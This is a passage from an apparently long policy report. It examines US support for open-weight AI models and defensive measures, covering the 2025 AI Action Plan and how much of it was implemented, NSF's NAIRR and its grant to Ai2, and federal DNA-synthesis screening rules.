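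NTIA called NAIRR a promising way to subsidise open models because NAIRR's work plan included open-source and open-science principles. A university team that cannot afford to train a large model can adapt an existing open one if given computing time. But the pilot supported many kinds of AI research, so only part of it counts as support for open models.

### The House task force

NTIA's advice also had support in Congress. In February 2024 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up a task force on AI with twelve members from each party. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. They delivered their report on 17 December 2024, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024).

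The task force found too little evidence to justify restricting open models, and said they encourage innovation and competition. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software, welcomed this as consistent with NTIA's finding.

Members wanted the government to monitor the risks of open models, focusing on demonstrable harms and physical threats. But Congress should avoid placing undue burdens on developers without "clear, demonstrable risk", according to the passage quoted in Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024).

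This standard is harder to meet than NTIA's. NTIA wanted warning signs that would let officials act before a dangerous open model was released. If Congress waits until a risk is demonstrable, the model that poses it may already be on thousands of computers.

The members also discussed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to authorise NAIRR. They recommended watching the pilot in preparation for "a possible full-scale NAIRR", but did not promise to fund one. By then Trump had won the presidential election, but both parties had accepted open release, so the change of president was unlikely to reverse that part of Biden's policy.

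### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a clause in Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of federal law. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

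The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not undo finished work. Commerce no longer had an order to collect safety-test results from the developers of the largest models. The study that Biden's order had commissioned from NTIA stayed on the agency's website, but nobody had to act on the monitoring plan.

Trump's government kept the NAIRR research pilot running under its old name, and the number of partner agencies rose from ten to twelve, as Bates reported for NSF in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. DARPA also continued the AI Cyber Challenge. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace Biden's DNA-screening framework, which kept the goal of screening but made the rules uncertain.

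The revocation of Biden's order did not close the US AI Safety Institute, because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had announced the institute within days of the order. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary testing work with companies. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Kyle had changed the name and priorities of Britain's institute in much the same way four months earlier.

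### Was the 2024 programme one policy?

Biden's order passes the document test only if NAIRR counts as support for open models, because the order did no more on open weights than ask for advice. NTIA's study passes more easily because it recommended that the government support openness and suggested defences such as improving phishing filters and helping vulnerable systems withstand attacks.

The study also partly passes the argument test, because it gives officials two reasons to strengthen defences as open models improve. NTIA wrote that the most effective way to reduce a risk would often lie "downstream of the model weights", meaning at a later point, such as when someone buys materials. It also warned that promoting openness could force the government to spend more on cyber defence.

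However, NTIA relied mainly on monitoring to make open release acceptable. Monitoring can show officials that an attack has become easier, but it is not defensive investment, because it does not make the attack any harder. Biden's own defensive measures had no stated connection with open weights and would have made just as much sense if every company had kept its models closed.

The programme was poorly funded. NAIRR had real supercomputers and partners, but only for a two-year pilot that Congress had not made permanent. The screening scheme attached a condition to research grants, which cost the government little. Agencies had to pay for the cyber trials from existing budgets. The monitoring plan, on which NTIA's case for open release depended, had no budget.

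## What did the 2025 US AI Action Plan promise, and how much of it was done?

In January 2025 Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI, and the White House published it on 23 July. Its three signatories were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and national security adviser. The public had sent in more than 10,000 comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a later hearing.

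*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) describes AI as a race in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The first of its three pillars covers innovation, the second covers data centres, power and the workers to build them, and the third covers diplomacy and security. The plan recommends 103 actions, counting one that appears twice. Five are about open models, and 15 are about cyber security, incident response, testing advanced models, or biosecurity.

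### The case for open models

The White House gave four reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on a closed model's provider. Businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside supplier. Academics need a model's weights, and sometimes its training data, for rigorous experiments. Open models could become the global standard in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The White House therefore wanted leading open models "founded on American values".

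Geostrategic value had become a more urgent reason to support open models since NTIA's study a year earlier. In the think tank CNAS's commentary on the plan, Caleb Withers noted that by July 2025 Chinese open models were ahead of American ones in both ability and use.

The White House also wrote that the developer should decide whether to release a model. This statement of principle would not stop Congress or a later president from restricting open release. Withers thought the plan arguably left room for NTIA's view that future models might justify restrictions. The plan's open-model section does not mention any danger from publishing weights.

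The first of the five recommended actions deals with the price of computing power. Buying a large amount often requires a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. The White House wanted NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation's NAIRR pilot to help create a market like those for oil or grain, where buyers can pay for immediate delivery or agree a price now for later delivery.

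The plan also promised to get researchers more computing time, models and data from technology companies through NAIRR, and to prepare NAIRR to run permanently on a "lean and sustainable" basis. OSTP would publish a new national strategy for AI research, and NTIA would bring companies and other groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

Only the NTIA action names open models. The other four would help many kinds of AI research, including work that never leads to a published model. None of the five has a budget, a deadline or enforcement power, though offers of help hardly need enforcement. The White House asked NTIA to promote open models but did not mention the monitoring plan that NTIA had proposed a year earlier.

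### The defensive recommendations

The plan's defensive sections address two dangers. AI systems that write better software will help both attackers and defenders, and many owners of power, water and other critical infrastructure have little money for protection. AI could also give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. The table lists the actions the White House recommended, omitting one duplicate.

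| Section | Recommended action | Lead agency | Enforcement power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Set up the AI-ISAC to share AI threat information across sectors | Homeland Security | None |
| Critical infrastructure | Give companies guidance on AI-specific weaknesses and threats | Homeland Security | None |
| Critical infrastructure | Tell companies about AI weaknesses that agencies know of | None named | None |
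| Secure-by-design AI | Refine the Pentagon's guidance on responsible and generative AI | Defense | None |
| Secure-by-design AI | Publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence | None |
| Incident response | Include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams | NIST, including CAISI | None |
| Incident response | Add AI to CISA's response playbooks | None named | Agency security chiefs would have to consult AI officials |
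| Incident response | Encourage the sharing of information on AI weaknesses | Defense, Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence | None |
| Frontier models | Test leading models for national security risks, with their developers | CAISI | None |
| Frontier models | Test rival countries' AI for backdoors and foreign influence | CAISI | None |
| Frontier models | Recruit leading AI researchers to federal agencies | None named | None |
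| Frontier models | Build and update national security tests | CAISI, with security agencies and research institutions | None |
| Biosecurity | Require federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen | None named | Yes, but agencies still had to design it |
| Biosecurity | Help DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | OSTP | None |

The White House gave no dollar figure for any action in the plan, and none of these 14 has a deadline. One of the plan's most specific commitments on timing was for CAISI to hold meetings on AI testing at least twice a year.

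The plan's strongest wording is on DNA screening. The White House wanted to require any institution with federal science funding to buy from suppliers with robust screening, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", meaning a supplier's own statement that it follows the rules. The government has leverage because it can refuse to fund a laboratory. But the rule would apply to buyers, so a company or individual without federal research money could still order from a supplier that does not screen.

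Elsewhere in the plan, the White House was willing to use pressure. It recommended restricting AI funding for states whose AI laws might make the money less effective, and using tariffs against allies that undercut American export controls. For cyber defence, it recommended guidance, standards and information sharing. The plan's cybersecurity section offers infrastructure owners only information, although the White House recognised that many were short of money.

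Some of the actions do not count as defensive investment. Testing models, like NTIA's monitoring plan, only gives the government early warning of what attackers may be able to do. The secure-by-design actions protect the government's own AI systems from tampering, such as corruption of their training data.

Even the actions for critical infrastructure are mainly about weaknesses in AI systems. A water company that uses no AI but has old, unpatched software would get little from guidance on AI-specific flaws. It might get more from the AI-ISAC if the centre also warned members about attackers who use AI.

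### One document, three pillars

Unlike Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan and Biden's order, the 2025 US AI Action Plan explicitly supports open-weight models. It also contains several defensive measures.

The 2025 AI Action Plan covers open models in Pillar I, cyber defence in Pillar II, and biosecurity and model testing in Pillar III. It never gives support for open models as a reason for stronger defences, or stronger defences as a reason to accept open models.

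The AI Action Plan's introduction sets out a principle for all three pillars: the United States must keep malicious people from misusing or stealing its advanced technology. This could cover the misuse of open models, but the plan does not apply it to them.

The section on testing has a more useful idea, which is that because American companies lead in AI, the dangers in their best models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This resembles Toner's adaptation buffer and NTIA's proposal to use closed models as an early warning. But the White House wrote about rival states and did not mention criminals or other individuals who might download a model. It also recommended more tests and more staff to run them, with no instruction to strengthen defences when a test finds something alarming.

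In the cyber section, the White House called AI systems "excellent defensive tools" that could help infrastructure owners stay ahead of attackers. The argument about sensitive data in Pillar I would also apply to a small power company that wanted to use an open model for cyber defense, but the White House did not repeat it in this section.

Unlike NTIA's study, the plan gives officials no reason to do more on defence as open models improve. The three officials may have had a connection between open models and defence in mind that they did not write down, since a list of 103 actions leaves little room for argument.

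### What force the plan has

The plan is a set of what the White House called "policy recommendations" for the administration to deliver, not a law or an order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the main proposals "just that — proposals" and noted that they rely on tools the federal government already has. Georgetown's AGORA archive lists the plan as "enacted" in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), but this can only mean that the White House adopted it. An agency does not break the law by ignoring a recommendation, and the plan cannot provide any money.

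The plan has political force because the heads of most of these agencies answer to the president, and OSTP oversees the work. An agency can carry out many of the recommendations with its existing staff and legal powers, for example by publishing guidance. Others need an executive order, an appropriation or a new law.

Trump signed three executive orders on the same day to carry out parts of the plan. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists their deadlines:

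- One order told agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures.
- Another sped up permits for data centres. Agencies had 10 days to identify environmental exemptions that already existed, and the Commerce Department was to offer support such as loans, grants and tax incentives.
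- The last gave Commerce 90 days to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology.

None of the orders dealt with open models, DNA screening or defending domestic networks. The export packages could include AI models and security measures, but their purpose was to win foreign customers. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* contrasts the orders, which had specific targets and timelines, with the many recommendations that agencies had no clear way to implement.

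Trump had already signed an order on DNA screening in May 2025 and one in June that amended earlier orders on cyber security, so the lack of a new order in July does not show that he had abandoned either subject. But the measures the plan added, such as the AI-ISAC and the sharing of data on suspicious DNA customers, began without a binding deadline.

### The House hearing of January 2026

When the plan came out, Kratsios expected agencies to carry it out within six to twelve months, according to Akin. Almost six months later, on 14 January 2026, he was the only witness at a hearing on the plan held by a subcommittee of the House Science Committee.

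In his written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) said that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". The three priorities he named were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. He did not mention open models, cyber defence or biosecurity.

Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, asked Kratsios how the United States could compete with China's open models. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, he replied that China was pushing open models because it was behind, and that giving away a weaker model was a sensible way to win users. He still wanted "a viable American option", since many countries that might buy American AI would prefer open models. He pointed to research funding from the National Science Foundation and to OpenAI's open model, which he called one of the most downloaded in the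 world. His reasons were commercial and diplomatic, and he did not mention defences.

Democrats asked whether the government still had the staff and money to carry out the plan. Haley Stevens of Michigan said the president's 2026 budget would cut $325 million and about 500 jobs from NIST, which has a leading role in several of the plan's defensive actions. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said that NIST had already dismissed more than 400 people and that the National Science Foundation had lost over a third of its staff.

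Stevens's figure was only a request, but the dismissals had already happened, and they are hard to reconcile with the plan's recommendation to recruit leading AI researchers to NIST and other agencies.

Kratsios replied that the administration had proposed a "consistent amount" of funding for AI while cutting elsewhere. This may be true of AI research grants, but it does not answer Stevens's point, because an agency that loses 500 jobs has fewer people to write standards and guidance, including on cyber security. Kratsios called the dismissals and the hiring of new technologists "separate issues", according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026). The new staff would come through the US Tech Force, under which companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir lend employees to the government for limited terms.

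Some Republicans also raised concerns about funding and permanence. Scott Franklin of Florida, who sits on the committee that writes spending bills, told Kratsios that policies need "the dollars to back it up". He asked which programmes Congress should keep funding to support the plan's computing and energy work. Kratsios chose small nuclear reactors and the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to government scientific data. He did not mention defence, but Franklin had not asked about it.

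The chairman, Jay Obernolte, wanted Congress to establish CAISI in law so that each new president would not have to reinvent it. Kratsios did not endorse a law, but he called CAISI important and agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

But he told Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on testing a handful of leading models, one of the jobs the plan had given CAISI. He thought NIST would do more good by developing ways to measure the specialised models that hospitals, banks and farms would use. That would help companies adopt AI, but the plan's reason for testing the leading models was to get early warning of new weapons and cyberattacks.

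Kratsios also said he was not familiar with the AI Workforce Research Hub, which the plan had asked the Labor Department to create. His office was coordinating the plan's 103 recommendations, though he could not be expected to know every one in detail.

### The Wilson Center audit

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked progress on the whole plan as of 27 August 2026, a month after Kratsios's twelve months had run out. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) required public evidence before it credited an agency with progress. Of the 103 recommendations:

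- 7 had a completed public output
- 54 were partly implemented
- 9 were in progress
- 33 were not publicly verifiable

The government had therefore completed or partly carried out 61 recommendations, or 59%. This is a good record after 13 months for a document with no legal force. But fewer than one in ten recommendations had been completed. A recommendation counted as completed once an agency had produced an administrative output, such as a document or a programme, whether or not the output had any effect outside the government.

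Some of the 33 items that the Wilson Center could not verify may be done or under way in secret, especially those on defence and intelligence. In the total, a request for public comments also counts as much as an upgrade of the power grid. The audit cannot show how much of the activity the plan caused, because some of it started earlier. For example, the Energy Department had identified 16 possible data-centre sites in April 2025, three months before the plan was published.

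Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document or announcing a programme, and less on those that depended on construction, appropriations, long cooperation between agencies, or agreements with companies and foreign governments.

The Commerce Department set up the export programme and received 78 applications, but by late August it had not publicly named any priority packages. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines, but the Wilson Center found no evidence yet of new capacity. The Center blamed this mainly on how hard it has become to build infrastructure in America, so money alone may not be enough.

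The plan had no budget of its own, but the administration could find large sums for a recommendation it wanted to carry out. The plan recommended investing in automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. The National Science Foundation first offered up to $100 million for them, and later announced a $400 million network, $380 million of it from the foundation's own funds.

*One Year Later*, from the trade publication GovCIO, listed six initiatives as the most significant since the plan. They included the Genesis Mission, the export programme, faster permits for data centres, and AI tools for civil servants and soldiers. None of the six was mainly about open models or defence against misuse.

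Going by the Wilson Center's pattern, the defensive recommendations should have been among the easier ones to carry out, since most call for guidance, standards or meetings. Model testing fits this pattern, as CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 done jointly with Britain's AISI. The Wilson Center could not find out how agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

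Biosecurity does not fit the pattern, because a lack of money cannot fully explain the gaps there. The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement that included the promised enforcement, though to replace Biden's screening framework officials mainly had to write new rules for grants that the government was already paying for. It also found no sign that OSTP had set up a way for DNA suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, which would have required little more than bringing the suppliers together.

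## Did money follow the US endorsement of open models?

The White House gave no budget to its five recommendations on open models, so agencies had to use money they already had or persuade companies to contribute. NSF carried out most of this work, and by late 2026 it had extended researchers' access to computing power and begun paying for a family of fully open models. Officials had not created the market for computing power that the White House wanted, and there is little sign that they finished the promised research strategy or held the meetings for small businesses.

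### A market for computing power

The market would offer spot sales for immediate use and forward contracts for later delivery. A professor who knows in January that her team will need 50,000 GPU-hours in September could use a forward contract to agree a price with a cloud company and put the exact cost in her grant application. The cloud company would have a buyer for hours that might otherwise go unused.

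Computing power is harder to trade than oil or grain because unused GPU-hours can't be stored, and an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one. Buyers and sellers would need standard contracts that specify the chip, network speed and date. This may be why the White House gave part of the job to NIST, the government's standards agency.

The Wilson Center found no federal spot or forward market for computing power, or anything similar, as of late August 2026. The closest development was a private one that month, when NVIDIA and six financial institutions signed memoranda to set up platforms through which investors could finance AI computing equipment. The agreements were not yet final. If they go ahead, they may help companies build more data centres, which could eventually lower prices, but they would not give start-ups a way to buy a few thousand GPU-hours without a long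 contract.

### What NAIRR provides

Two of the recommendations were to get companies to contribute more to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the pilot that NSF began under Biden, and to prepare it to run permanently.

According to NSF, NAIRR has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students across all 50 states. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government have supplied resources. More recently, NSF reported over 800 projects in September 2026, and Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counted about 900 research teams and educators. These figures measure slightly different things, but they all show growth from the 400 teams NSF reported when it invited bids to run a permanent version.

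Much of what these teams receive is computing power that companies lend or give. The cloud company Voltage Park, for example, promised one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to NSF. Britain valued its 160,000 GPU-hours for open-source teams at more than £500,000, and at that rate Voltage Park's contribution would be worth over £3 million. This lets NSF offer researchers far more computing than it could buy, but it makes NAIRR depend on companies that can stop contributing.

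NSF does not report how many NAIRR projects involve open models. The projects it mentions include work on agriculture, drug discovery and cybersecurity, and a team can use NAIRR without publishing a model.

The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, Government Executive (2026) reported. On 1 September NSF instead awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the University of Texas's computing centre. Its staff will run a single website for finding and requesting resources, train researchers to use those resources, and coordinate the companies and agencies that provide them.

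The award works out at $7 million a year, which pays for people and software and leaves the computing to other providers. This fits the White House's request for a "lean" NAIRR, but the number of researchers NAIRR can help will still depend mainly on what companies and other agencies give. NSF also has a separate $100 million programme, announced in *New NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs*, which should add some public computing capacity for AI-assisted science in general.

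### Will Congress make NAIRR permanent?

NAIRR has no appropriation account of its own, so NSF has to find money for it within its general budget each year. Congress funds NSF through six accounts, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, for broad purposes such as research, education and major equipment. In its fiscal 2026 request, NSF said it would continue to support the NAIRR pilot.

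The CREATE AI Act would establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in law. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July 2023, and two senators from each party reintroduced it on 29 April 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. In June the House Science Committee approved the House version 29–0, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

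The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the committee vote as the bill's latest step. Congress seems to agree on NAIRR, but the bill does not appear to have become law more than three years after the first version.

Passing the act would not necessarily bring more money. The House version would fund NAIRR from donations by federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The main gain would be to make it legally harder for a later president or NSF director to close the pilot, which survived the revocation of Biden's order because NSF chose to keep it.

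### The research strategy and the small-business meetings

OSTP was supposed to publish the new national strategy for AI research. NSF had already invited public comments for one in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan came out. In January 2026 the House Science Committee could still cite only that invitation as progress. The Wilson Center's August audit discussed two other science strategies from the administration but not this one. OSTP may have been working on the strategy privately, but does not appear to have published it by then.

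NTIA's task was to hold meetings to help smaller businesses adopt open models. It was a natural choice because it had run the 2024 consultation on open weights, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* pointed out. There is no clear public record that the meetings took place. They would have been cheap to hold, and NTIA would have had good reason to publicise them, so it probably did little.

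The White House plan also left out federal purchasing as a way to support open models. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the plan does not encourage federal agencies to use them. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, had argued in 2023 that the government could create a market for open-source technology by buying it. Agencies could still choose open models, but a federal purchasing preference would have brought the models' developers revenue every year.

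### The grant to Ai2

The largest identifiable federal grant for open models went to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would contribute $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. Ai2 is to use scientific data and literature to train language models that can also handle images and other kinds of data. Four universities are taking part. NSF expected the first applications to include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do.

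The Action Plan can hardly have caused the grant, although Kratsios said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work". The grant began on 15 August, 23 days after the White House published the plan, and reviewers take much longer than that to assess an application of this size. The award number also begins with 24, which in NSF's system normally marks a proposal from fiscal 2024, when Biden was president. The administration deserves credit for approving the grant, but Ai2 would probably have applied and might well have won without the plan.

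The $152 million total overstates the cash. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, a notice on a website for engineering researchers, describes NVIDIA's share as technology, resources and expertise. NVIDIA also gains from the project because people who run open models on their own machines need chips, most of which NVIDIA sells.

NSF will pay its $75 million share over five years. By June 2026 it had obligated $18.1 million, or 24%, according to a copy of the award record for *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*. HigherGov, a database of government awards, showed the same figure in November 2025. An even split would give Ai2 only $15 million a year, so the figure is not a sign that NSF was holding back. But NSF had not committed the other $57 million and will have to fund it from later budgets.

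### What Ai2 has released

Along with its models' weights, Ai2 releases the training data, the code and saved copies of the models from different stages of training, so other researchers can repeat the work or change one step and see what happens. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of the computing in a training effort goes on experiments before the final model. Other laboratories can avoid paying to repeat those experiments if Ai2 publishes the results.

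The project's releases, listed on Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page, include:

- Olmo 3, Ai2's main family of language models (November 2025)
- DR Tulu, a method for training AI agents that write long research reports (November 2025)
- Molmo 2, which answers questions about images and video (December 2025)
- SERA, a programming agent that can adapt to a particular body of code (January 2026)
- Olmo Hybrid, a language model that needs about half the training data of earlier models in some cases (March 2026)

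All of these releases came out before the project's own computing cluster, built with NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, began operating in May 2026. Ai2 was already publishing Olmo and Molmo models before it had the grant, so it is hard to say how many of the releases it would have made without the grant, and the cluster is the project's clearest addition.

*Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents Ai2's five latest models, which have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 trained the largest in about a week on 128 chips of the same type as those in the new cluster, so OMAI probably contributed. The models are small enough for a university team with modest equipment to study how abilities develop during training, and Ai2 released 1,707 saved copies for this purpose.

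These releases are useful to scientists, and few other organisations publish as much. But the White House wanted leading American models that could become world standards, and building those requires far more computing. In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left because he wanted to work on the largest models. The institute's chairman, Bill Hilf, told the technology news site GeekWire that such work was "really hard to do" inside a non-profit.

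GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft by May, including the core of the Olmo team. One was Hannaneh Hajishirzi, whom Ai2's project page lists as a co-leader of OMAI. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed, and Hilf said the leadership departures would not affect the project. Still, a public grant for open models had helped support researchers who could earn a living more easily at a company with billions to spend.

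NSF did not mention misuse or defence when it announced the project. The omission matters little for models as small as Olmicro, but it could matter more if Ai2 builds stronger biology models, since NTIA suggested in 2024 that models trained on biological data might be the best candidates for a targeted restriction. NSF could have paid for a study of that risk as part of the grant.

### NSF's budget

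While NSF was starting these projects, Trump twice asked Congress to cut its budget by more than half. For fiscal 2026, Congress instead cut it by 3%, to $8.75 billion, according to the Association of American Universities. For fiscal 2027, Trump requested $3.96 billion, a 54.7% cut, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. The House later passed a stopgap bill to fund the government through 11 December, according to ExecutiveGov, so NSF probably began the new fiscal year without a full-year budget.

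The proposed cut for fiscal 2027 alone is about $4.8 billion, more than sixty times what NSF has promised Ai2 over five years.

Kratsios told Congress that the administration was protecting AI while cutting other research, and the budget details partly support him. According to the Congressional Research Service, the major equipment account was the only one of NSF's six accounts to grow in the fiscal 2026 request, by 7.3%. The award record shows that Ai2's grant comes from this account. But the request would have cut NSF's main research account by 58%. That account funds many of the scientists who are supposed to use Ai2's models, and laboratories that lose their funding can make only limited use of a free model.

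NSF could support open models in fiscal 2026 mainly because Congress rejected the president's budget, although the president's own plan had called for that support.

### Money, computing power or a promise?

Ai2's grant was the only federal money specifically for building open models, and NSF had obligated $18.1 million of it by June 2026. That is far more than Britain spent on open models, but small for a country that wants to lead the world in them. NSF put $380 million into remotely operated laboratories, which the plan also recommended. Researchers received more in computing power, much of it from companies, and could use it for many kinds of AI work.

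The government helped most American developers of open models mainly by promising to let them decide whether to release their models. OpenAI could publish its open model in August 2025 without a federal grant, as long as it knew the government would not stop it. The White House could give that assurance without asking Congress for anything.

A promise also suited large companies better than universities and small non-profits, which were already free to publish their models but lacked money for computing. The administration gave universities and non-profits some of that money while asking Congress to halve the budget of the agency that provided it.

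## Was DNA-synthesis screening made compulsory, enforced and paid for?

The White House could keep its promise to developers of open models by leaving them alone, but its promise on DNA screening needed new rules, and officials to check that suppliers follow them. The government issued the rules on 5 November 2026, more than 15 months after the Action Plan, and they will not take full effect until October 2027. They bind only recipients of federal life-science research funding. NIST has to do much of the work but does not appear to have received extra funding for it.

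### How a supplier screens an order

A biologist who needs a gene can paste its sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Before filling the order, a supplier that screens checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order. Suppose a university team is developing a vaccine and orders part of a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's staff ship the DNA once they confirm that the team works at the university and that the order fits its research. If they can't confirm this, they hold the order and report it to the authorities, such as the FBI.

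Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a sequence of concern. Government lists of regulated pathogens and toxins are an obvious starting point, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) argued in guidance published in the Federal Register (2023) that lists alone were not enough, because sequences from unregulated organisms can also cause harm in a new genetic setting. A wider definition catches more dangerous orders but also flags more harmless ones, which take time to review.

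Companies began screening long before any government required it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists showed they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s private developers offered screening software for voluntary use. They describe what followed in the United States as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

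### The 2024 framework relied on suppliers' word

On 29 April 2024 OSTP, the White House science office, released the screening framework that Biden had ordered. It required federal grant-holders to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed it, but did not oblige any company to screen. Grant-holders faced the same condition when buying benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory.

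OSTP (2024) wrote that the framework "helps manage the risks of AI so that we can seize its benefits". This is close to the argument for pairing support for open models with defensive investment, since it presents a defence as what lets a technology spread. But OSTP was writing about AI in biology generally and did not distinguish open models from closed ones.

Suppliers declared their own compliance with the framework in a statement signed by someone with authority in the company. They renewed it by 1 January each year and promised to tell customers if they stopped complying. A scientist could meet the funding condition by finding that statement on the supplier's website, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for buyers, *Customers* (2025). The centre's guide for suppliers, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), explains that companies could choose their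 own screening software but were supposed to apply NIST's standards where these existed.

A supplier with poor screening software could therefore sign the statement in good faith. A supplier that lied ran some legal and commercial risk, but the buyer had no practical way to detect the lie.

The funding condition was due to start 180 days after release, in October 2024. OSTP then added a grace period, and the condition took effect on 26 April 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and the Energy Department each issued a notice to implement it, as Penn State records on its page for researchers.

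Some universities went further than the framework required. Texas A&M's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied it to all the university's life-science research, regardless of who funded it, including work the university supported abroad. A single purchasing rule is easier to run than separate rules for federally funded and other research, so a condition on federal grants can also reach some research without federal funding.

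The framework was also due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. Suppliers at first had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code, but from that date they would have to check stretches of 50. The definition of a sequence of concern would widen at the same time to include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it did not come from a regulated organism.

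### The missed deadline

Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, nine days after the funding condition took effect. It gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" Biden's framework, according to the text quoted in Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*. The revised or replacement framework was to take a "commonsense approach" and still encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. OSTP had used the same three adjectives when it announced Biden's framework a year earlier, so the two administrations did not disagree about the aim.

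Most of the order concerned risky research on pathogens, but its penalties also applied to DNA-synthesis screening. An institution that broke the rules could lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The Action Plan called for enforcement 11 weeks later. That call mostly repeated what Trump had already ordered for reasons that had little to do with AI. The plan's main addition was a request that OSTP help suppliers share data on suspicious customers.

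Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, urged OSTP to hold whole institutions responsible for violations and to have the rule written into law (Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*).

The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 without a replacement, which left grant-holders with rules that the government had promised to discard. In September 2026, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page run by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), still said it would be updated once the new framework was available.

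The reason for the delay is unclear, but OSTP was coordinating the Action Plan's 103 recommendations over the same months, which may have slowed its work. The order's new policy on risky pathogen research was also late, arriving only in the summer of 2026. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would complicate the rules.

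The Wilson Center was right in August 2026 that no replacement existed. Ten weeks later the White House published one.

### What the new policy changed

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (NSTM-6) replaces the 2024 framework. The fullest account of the new policy is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

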